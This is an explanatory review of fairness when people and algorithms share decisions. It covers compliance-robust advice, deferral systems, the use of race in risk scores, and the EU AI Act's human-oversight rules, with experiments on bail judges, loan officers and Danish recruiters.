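To choose between a blind and an aware tool, a designer has to know what the judge believes. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, look for advice that is safe without this knowledge. They call advice *compliance-robustly fair* if, no matter which recommendations the judge follows, the gap between groups is no wider than it would be if the judge decided alone. They mainly measure this gap among people who deserve the favourable decision. In a bail court, it would be the difference in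 release rates between groups, counting only defendants who would not reoffend.

Suppose a judge releases 60% of these harmless defendants who are Black and 80% of those who are white. The table compares two tools that each treat the groups equally.

| Judge follows the tool for | Tool releases 90% of both groups | Tool releases 80% of both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Black 60%, white 80% (gap 20 points) | Black 60%, white 80% (gap 20 points) |
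| Black defendants only | Black 90%, white 80% (gap 10 points) | Black 80%, white 80% (no gap) |
| White defendants only | Black 60%, white 90% (gap 30 points) | Black 60%, white 80% (gap 20 points) |
| Everyone | Black 90%, white 90% (no gap) | Black 80%, white 80% (no gap) |

The 90% tool is fair on its own, but it widens the gap if the judge follows it only for white defendants. The 80% tool can't widen the gap, whatever the judge does. Ge and colleagues prove that advice has this property exactly when it meets three conditions:

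judge's leniency ≤ tool's leniency, for every type of case in the group the judge treats worse

tool's leniency ≤ judge's leniency, for every type of case in the group the judge treats better

tool's own gap ≤ judge's gap

Under the first two conditions, following the tool can only raise the lower release rate or reduce the higher one. The third condition prevents the tool from creating a larger gap in the opposite direction. The proof also covers judges who follow the advice at random or choose a figure between their own estimate and the tool's.

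The guarantee limits how accurate the tool can be. If the judge is jailing 20% of harmless white defendants, a compliance-robust tool can't recommend releasing more of them. It also can't correct a judge who is too lenient with Black defendants. The definition also doesn't depend on which group the gap favors. A tool that released all harmless Black defendants and 80% of harmless white ones would meet it, although following that tool would reverse the judge's 20-point gap without shrinking it.

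The guarantee also does not make decisions fair, because a judge who ignores the tool keeps the original gap. If the judge is already perfectly fair, the only advice that meets the guarantee is a copy of the judge's own decisions, because any change the judge made for one group alone would create a gap.

Ge and colleagues show that compliance-robust advice can be more accurate than an unfair judge if the judge is sometimes too harsh on the worse-treated group or too lenient with the better-treated one. But it may be impossible for the tool to also be fair on its own.

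Suppose 90% of one group and 10% of another would repay a loan, and nothing else in the data distinguishes the applicants. A lender estimates 90% for the first group and 5% for the second. A tool that raises the second estimate to 10% makes the estimates more accurate and is compliance-robust. But to be fair on its own, a tool would have to give both groups the same estimate. The most accurate shared estimate is 50%, which has an average squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the lender's estimates. Ge and colleagues conclude that it may be better to use a tool that is accurate and compliance-robust but unfair on its own. A tool can have all three properties if the most accurate decisions would be fair.

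They tested the idea in a simulation based on 22,433 sentencing decisions in Virginia from 2000 to 2004. They used the earlier decisions to model how each judge sentenced without the state's risk tool, and the later ones to model when judges followed it. They then simulated how 170 judges would have responded to other tools.

The most accurate tool widened the racial gap for 54% of the judges. The most accurate tool that was fair on its own widened it for 14% and made 27% of the judges less accurate. The compliance-robust tool improved accuracy and fairness for almost every judge and widened the gap slightly for only two.

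These results depend on how well the researchers modelled the judges. They assumed that judges would follow a new tool in the same kinds of cases as the old one. The theoretical guarantee does not need this assumption, but it does require knowing how the judge decides without advice. If estimates of how the judge decides are wrong by up to 5 percentage points, the gap could widen by as much as 20 points. The simulation suggests that Virginia's real tool made nearly every judge less fair, but Stevenson and Doleac, who studied the same tool, found no statistically significant change in the racial gap across the state. Errors in the simulated judges may explain some of this difference.

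### Dividing the cases between people and the algorithm

Instead of advising a person on every case, an algorithm can decide some cases and leave the rest to the person. The usual method passes on the cases where the algorithm is unsure. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argue that the system should also consider how well the person would do. If the algorithm is bad at recognising an unusual kind of melanoma but the doctor is worse, the algorithm should still decide. They call their method *learning to defer*, and train the system to minimise

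total error = sum over all cases of [(1 − s) × algorithm's error + s × person's error]

where s is 1 if the system passes the case to the person and 0 if it doesn't. They can also add a penalty for differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates. The system then learns to pass on fewer cases from a group that the person treats unfairly.

Madras and colleagues tested this on the COMPAS data and on health records. When a simulated judge was unreliable about younger defendants, the system passed more of the older defendants' cases to the judge. When the judge was heavily biased, it passed along cases from the two racial groups at different rates to offset the bias. In both situations it did better than a system that used only the algorithm's uncertainty.

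The judges in these tests, however, were other algorithms. To represent what a real judge might know, the researchers gave the simulated judge data on whether each defendant later committed a violent offence. No real judge would have this information, which is part of the outcome the system was built to predict.

An agency with several staff can also choose which of them gets each case. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, tried this with about 25,000 Twitter posts, some of them offensive. They simulated 20 moderators, of whom 15 were less accurate on posts in African-American English and the other five were less accurate on other posts. One version of their system aimed for overall accuracy, while a "minimax-fair" version aimed to reduce errors in whichever group of posts had the most.

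| Share of posts classified correctly | African-American English | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 96% | 86% |
| System trained for overall accuracy | 97% | 89% |
| Minimax-fair system | 97% | 98% |
| Existing method for choosing workers | 95% | 97% |

The minimax-fair system nearly closed the gap without losing accuracy, though an existing method did almost as well. Keswani and colleagues also report better results than the alternatives when real online workers supplied the labels. In both tests, the "correct" answer was a label people had given the post earlier. If those people were quicker to call African-American English offensive, a system could score well by copying their bias.

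Dividing cases between a person and an algorithm can create a gap between groups even if both are fair. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) gives an example in which the person and the algorithm are each right half of the time and treat two groups equally, but every way of combining them that is right more often than that is unfair.

For example, suppose a bank receives applications from 100 creditworthy people in each of two groups, and the algorithm and the loan officer would each approve 50 people per group. In group A they would approve different people, so a system that sent each application to whichever was right would approve all 100. In group B they would approve the same 50, so the system could approve only those. Nobody loses a loan, but only group A benefits. Something similar happened with skin diagnosis, where generalists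 improved more on light skin than on dark skin.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) warns that systems that pass cases on without regard to fairness may aggravate existing biases. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) points out that being passed on can itself be a burden. A patient may have to wait for a specialist, and a welfare applicant in Amsterdam might have had to hand over bank records. If the algorithm is less sure about one group, its members will bear more of these burdens even if the final decisions are equally accurate across groups.

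The opposite complaint is that some people never get a human decision. If a court learned that its judge was biased against Black defendants, a system of this kind might have the algorithm decide most Black defendants' cases and the judge decide white defendants' cases. Black defendants might get more accurate decisions but lose the chance to explain themselves. The court could avoid this by replacing or retraining the judge.

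### The argument over using race

Each of these approaches may require an agency to treat people differently based on race or sex. An aware tool uses the attribute to calculate a score, a compliance-robust tool sets different leniency limits for each group, and a system that divides cases may send similar people to different decision-makers.

American law makes it difficult for algorithms to use sensitive attributes. Courts generally allow a government body to classify people by race only if doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race or sex, so setting a cut-off for each group could be illegal even if the aim was to offset a manager's bias. Using sex is sometimes easier to justify. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a challenge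 to COMPAS's use of sex because it made the predictions more accurate. The European Union also restricts the processing of data about race and some other attributes.

Designers can use the attribute to build and test a system without using it to score anyone. Keswani and colleagues' minimax-fair method, for example, requires people's group membership during training, but the finished system can run without it. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) studies how to divide medical images between doctors and an algorithm when the system in use isn't given the patient's group. Restricting the attribute to development avoids some of the legal risk, but it doesn't correct a judge's mistaken belief about a group.

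A court could correct that belief without putting race into any individual's score. If defendants with the same record reoffend at the same rate in both groups, the court could tell judges this during their training. In the first example above, the aware tool adds only this fact. But judges may not remember it during a hearing that lasts a few minutes.

The main moral objection to using race in a risk score is that people should answer for their own actions, not those of others of their race. Defenders can reply that every risk score is based on the behaviour of others. A 19-year-old, for example, gets a high score because other 19-year-olds reoffended. But everyone is young at some point, while race stays the same for life and governments have a long history of using it to deny people their rights. These differences are a reason to accept age in a score but reject race.

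Another objection is that the data may be wrong about the group. For years, American laboratories used formulas that gave Black patients higher estimates of kidney function than other patients with the same test result, age and sex. This could delay specialist care or a place on the transplant list. In 2021, a task force of two kidney organisations recommended a formula without race. The designers of the older formulas included race because it made the estimates fit their study data better, so a better fit is not enough to justify using race.

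Leaving out a sensitive attribute can also do harm. In Broward County, a high-risk COMPAS rating overstated women's risk relative to men's, and a score that accounted for sex could have prevented this.

The case for including race in a score is weaker in criminal courts. Arrest data may not reveal whether a difference between races comes from behaviour or policing, so a score that uses race could give official support to a judge's prejudice. Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment suggests this danger is real, because participants accepted fewer women when charts showed how gender had affected the prediction. Before adding race to a score, a court would at least need to know that its judges overestimate the difference between groups and that its data don't exaggerate it too.

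## The European Union's requirement of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on people to limit the harm that biased algorithms do. It requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, which include many tools for courts, hospitals and benefits offices. This oversight can protect against discrimination only if the person overseeing a system notices discriminatory advice and corrects it.

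### What the AI Act requires

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes helping judges to interpret facts and apply the law. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the example of software that helps to draft judgments. The list also includes hiring, credit scoring and decisions about who qualifies for public benefits or healthcare services. The Act also treats many diagnostic tools as high-risk because they are medical devices that need an outside safety assessment.

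The Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, usually the company that develops a system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's current text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The article does not mention the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice, or unequal reliance between groups.

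Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that a duty to make people aware of a bias will be hard to enforce. They also object that the Act puts this duty on providers, although automation bias depends partly on conditions at the deployer's workplace. For example, a provider might warn caseworkers not to trust a score too much, while the agency gives them three minutes per case. Awareness may not help much either, since a warning about the model's bias had no significant effect on its own in the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues.

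*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. The article does not require deployers to compare how often staff override the system for different groups.

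The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other biometric features. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The Act does not require this second confirmation for systems used by benefits offices or courts.

### Sensitive data for detecting bias

An agency can't tell whether its staff override a tool more often for one race than another unless it knows people's race. EU data protection law normally forbids organisations from processing data about race, religion, health and a few other characteristics, which it calls *special categories*. Sex, age and nationality are not special categories, so agencies can use them under the ordinary rules.

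The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, added an Article 4a that lets organisations use special-category data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and if they:

- could not do the job with other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records;
- limit re-use of the data and protect people's identities, for example by replacing names with codes;
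- control and document who has access;
- give no other party access;
- delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends;
- record why they needed it.

The Act originally gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to deployers, which matters because a provider can test its tool but usually can't see what staff do with the advice. For example, only the deployer's files would show that caseworkers cancel more wrong flags for white claimants than for Black ones. Article 4a does not require deployers to check for such differences.

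The conditions guard against a real risk, since a list of people's race or illnesses could be used to discriminate against them. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the permission narrow, according to National Law Review. The ban on giving other parties access may make independent checks harder. An agency would probably have to run outside researchers' tests itself and give them only totals, as Amsterdam did for journalists.

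### Which rules apply now

The European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules in November 2025, and the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Union's stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Original date | Current position |
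|---|---|---|
| AI training for staff | 2 February 2025 | Applies, in a weaker form |
| Permission to use special-category data to find bias | 2 August 2026 | Applies, and now covers deployers |
| Articles 14 and 26 for courts, benefits, hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The training duty is now weaker. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

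If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, the rules cover it only once its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using a credit-scoring tool bought in 2027, before the rules applied, indefinitely without meeting them, as long as the tool stayed unchanged. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

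### When a score counts as the decision

An older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

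The word "solely" might let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer suggests. Because officials checked each case, the Dutch data protection authority did not apply Article 22 to the childcare-benefits model.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that supplies banks with credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, both companies might avoid responsibility for an automated decision, and the customer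 would lose the protection of Article 22.

How much people rely on a score therefore has legal consequences, but the Court did not set a percentage. Under this test, the score probably determines the decision at a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score. It probably does not for a judge like the one in Dane County, who set cash bail in only about half of the cases where the tool recommended it.

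An average can hide differences between groups. Suppose loan officers refuse 98 of 100 foreign applicants with a low score, but only 60 of 100 citizens with the same score. The average refusal rate of 79% suggests that the officers use some discretion, yet they almost always follow the score when the applicant is foreign. The court's judgment does not address this situation.

Article 22 also leaves open whether human involvement makes decisions fairer. An officer who often departs from a score makes the decision less automatic, but prejudice may be the reason for departing from it.

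### Professionals with fair and discriminatory advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, which represented doing a job. Each also received 100 tokens that grew to 300 and chose how many to give back, which represented repaying a loan. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well at each task. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models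 left out gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. They earned more if the applicants they chose did well. The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to have advice from a fair model and 477 to have advice from a generic one. Those with a model saw its overall grade for each applicant, with plus and minus signs for each characteristic. The researchers told people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told people with the fair model that it would not.

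The professionals were about as likely to follow the generic models as the fair ones. Each group made about 5,700 choices, so by a rough calculation the experiment could have detected a difference of 2 or 3 percentage points.

The advice also changed whom they chose. Without AI, their choices were biased against men, although 51% had said they preferred male applicants. This bias disappeared with the fair models, while the generic models introduced a bias against women and Italians. The fair models did not reduce bias by nationality. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and people's preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it. This partly fits what Gillis and colleagues predicted for tools that ignore the group.

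These results are evidence against the assumption that a person will correct discrimination. The professionals knew about it, because the researchers had warned them and the screen showed them when being a man had raised an applicant's grade. But they had a financial reason to follow the generic models, which predicted performance better than the fair ones (about 91% accuracy compared with 85%). These figures may be too high, because the researchers did not test the models on separate data. The experiment mainly shows that people may not give up money to avoid discriminating, even when they can see that they are doing it.

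Follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers support this reading. Participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They thought they were better than AI at judging individual cases and "soft" qualities such as how someone came across in an interview. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The AI Act lets overseers override the AI but, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, leaves it unclear whose idea of fairness they should apply.

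Professionals may be more careful at work than in the experiment, since a real discriminatory decision affects someone's livelihood and could lead to a lawsuit. But they may also feel more pressure at work to follow a tool that their employer has bought and expects them to use.

### Recruiters in Denmark

A study of real recruiters had more encouraging results. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, from April 2023 to July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI suggested 100 people from a database of over 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through these suggestions before doing their own search, or skip them. They contacted an average of 23 people per vacancy.

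The study measured gender balance with this ratio:

parity ratio = share of available women contacted / share of available men contacted

A ratio of 1 means that women and men had the same chance of hearing from a recruiter. If recruiters contacted 68 of 800 available women and 100 of 1,000 available men, the shares would be 8.5% and 10%, and the ratio would be 0.85. The table gives the average ratios. For the AI alone, it shows what the ratio would have been if Jobindex had contacted the AI's top suggestions automatically.

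| Candidates | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the suggestions | 0.85 |
| of these, candidates from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| of these, candidates from the recruiter's own search | 0.88 |

Recruiters contacted a more balanced group than the AI would have contacted alone. Kaya and Bogers also conclude that recruiters and AI together did better than recruiters alone. That conclusion is weaker because recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, partly based on how difficult the job seemed and its industry.

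The AI's own figures suggest that this choice matters. Its top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71 for the jobs where recruiters looked at them, which implies about 0.68 for the jobs where they did not. The two sets of jobs therefore differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter made a choice, while the apparent benefit of combining recruiters with AI was only 0.04. (The paper's text gives this benefit as 0.063, but the averages in its table differ by 0.041.)

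Comparing recruiters with the AI on the same jobs avoids this problem, and in that comparison the ratio rose from 0.71 to 0.85. The rise doesn't show that recruiters noticed and corrected gender bias, because Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender from them. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the AI may have learned from older data, collected when recruiters could still see names and photos. If so, recruiters who judged only work history and skills might have contacted more women without trying to.

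The ratio also does not account for qualifications. If fewer women than men in the database are electricians, a recruiter who contacts every qualified electrician will have a ratio below 1 without treating anyone unfairly. But women were also less likely than men to hear from a recruiter in some fields where most of the CVs came from women, such as childcare (a ratio of 0.73).

One author works at Jobindex, so a similar study by outsiders would be useful. Even so, the study covers about 1.3 million real contacts. Candidates were about as likely to respond positively when the recruiter had contacted a more balanced group.

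The two studies differ partly because their participants had different tasks. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw each applicant's gender and had to choose one of two people. The Danish recruiters could not see gender and could add as many of their own candidates as they liked. Their own searches produced the most balanced results, but Article 14 describes a different kind of oversight. A judge deciding whether to release or detain a defendant cannot broaden the choice in this way.

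### Does an oversight rule protect people or the tool?

Ben Green, who ran the bail experiments with Chen, argues that oversight rules can make matters worse, because the promise of oversight makes a flawed tool look acceptable without making it safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He says governments defend risky algorithms by promising that a person will catch the mistakes, but research suggests that people often can't do this reliably.

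Green adds that oversight can shift blame to the staff with the least power to fix the problem. Suppose a benefits office buys a tool that wrongly flags disabled claimants, then has each caseworker review 60 flagged files a day. When the mistakes are discovered, the managers and the vendor can blame the caseworkers, who approved every decision.

According to Albright, Kentucky's judges could shift blame to the legislature, but a junior caseworker may have nobody else to blame. In either case, requiring a person to make the final decision does not ensure that the people who chose the tool are held responsible for its effects.

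Human oversight sometimes works, despite Green's evidence of failures. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County corrected many wrong scores. At Jobindex, the parity ratio rose from 0.73 among candidates recruiters only saw in their search results to 0.85 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think that more careful consideration made the selection more balanced, which would be a reason to give reviewers enough time. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had both a warning and the power to override, so these alone are not enough.

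An agency can test whether its own oversight works, for example by adding invented claims with deliberate errors to the normal workload. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 200 invented claimants without a disability and 200 with one, and staff correct 120 errors in the first group (60%) and 90 in the second (45%). The gap is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10. The agency would know that its staff miss many errors in both groups and are probably less likely to correct those affecting disabled claimants.

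An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight. It cites an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they were told how the algorithm worked. Gaudeul and colleagues likewise recommend testing the decisions people make with AI, not just the AI's advice. They also suggest that staff explain their overrides and receive information about their own performance and biases.

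Green would go further and require agencies to justify the algorithm and show that their staff can oversee it before they use it. The public would also have a say in whether to adopt it. This would prevent some of the harm that monitoring can only detect afterwards, but it would delay tools that are better than the staff's existing practice. A limited trial is a possible compromise. The 2026 amendment gives member states until August 2027 to set up at least one *regulatory sandbox*, in which organisations can test AI systems under supervision. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest using sandboxes to study human oversight. A trial would address Green's objection only if the agency were willing to abandon the tool when staff failed to correct its mistakes.
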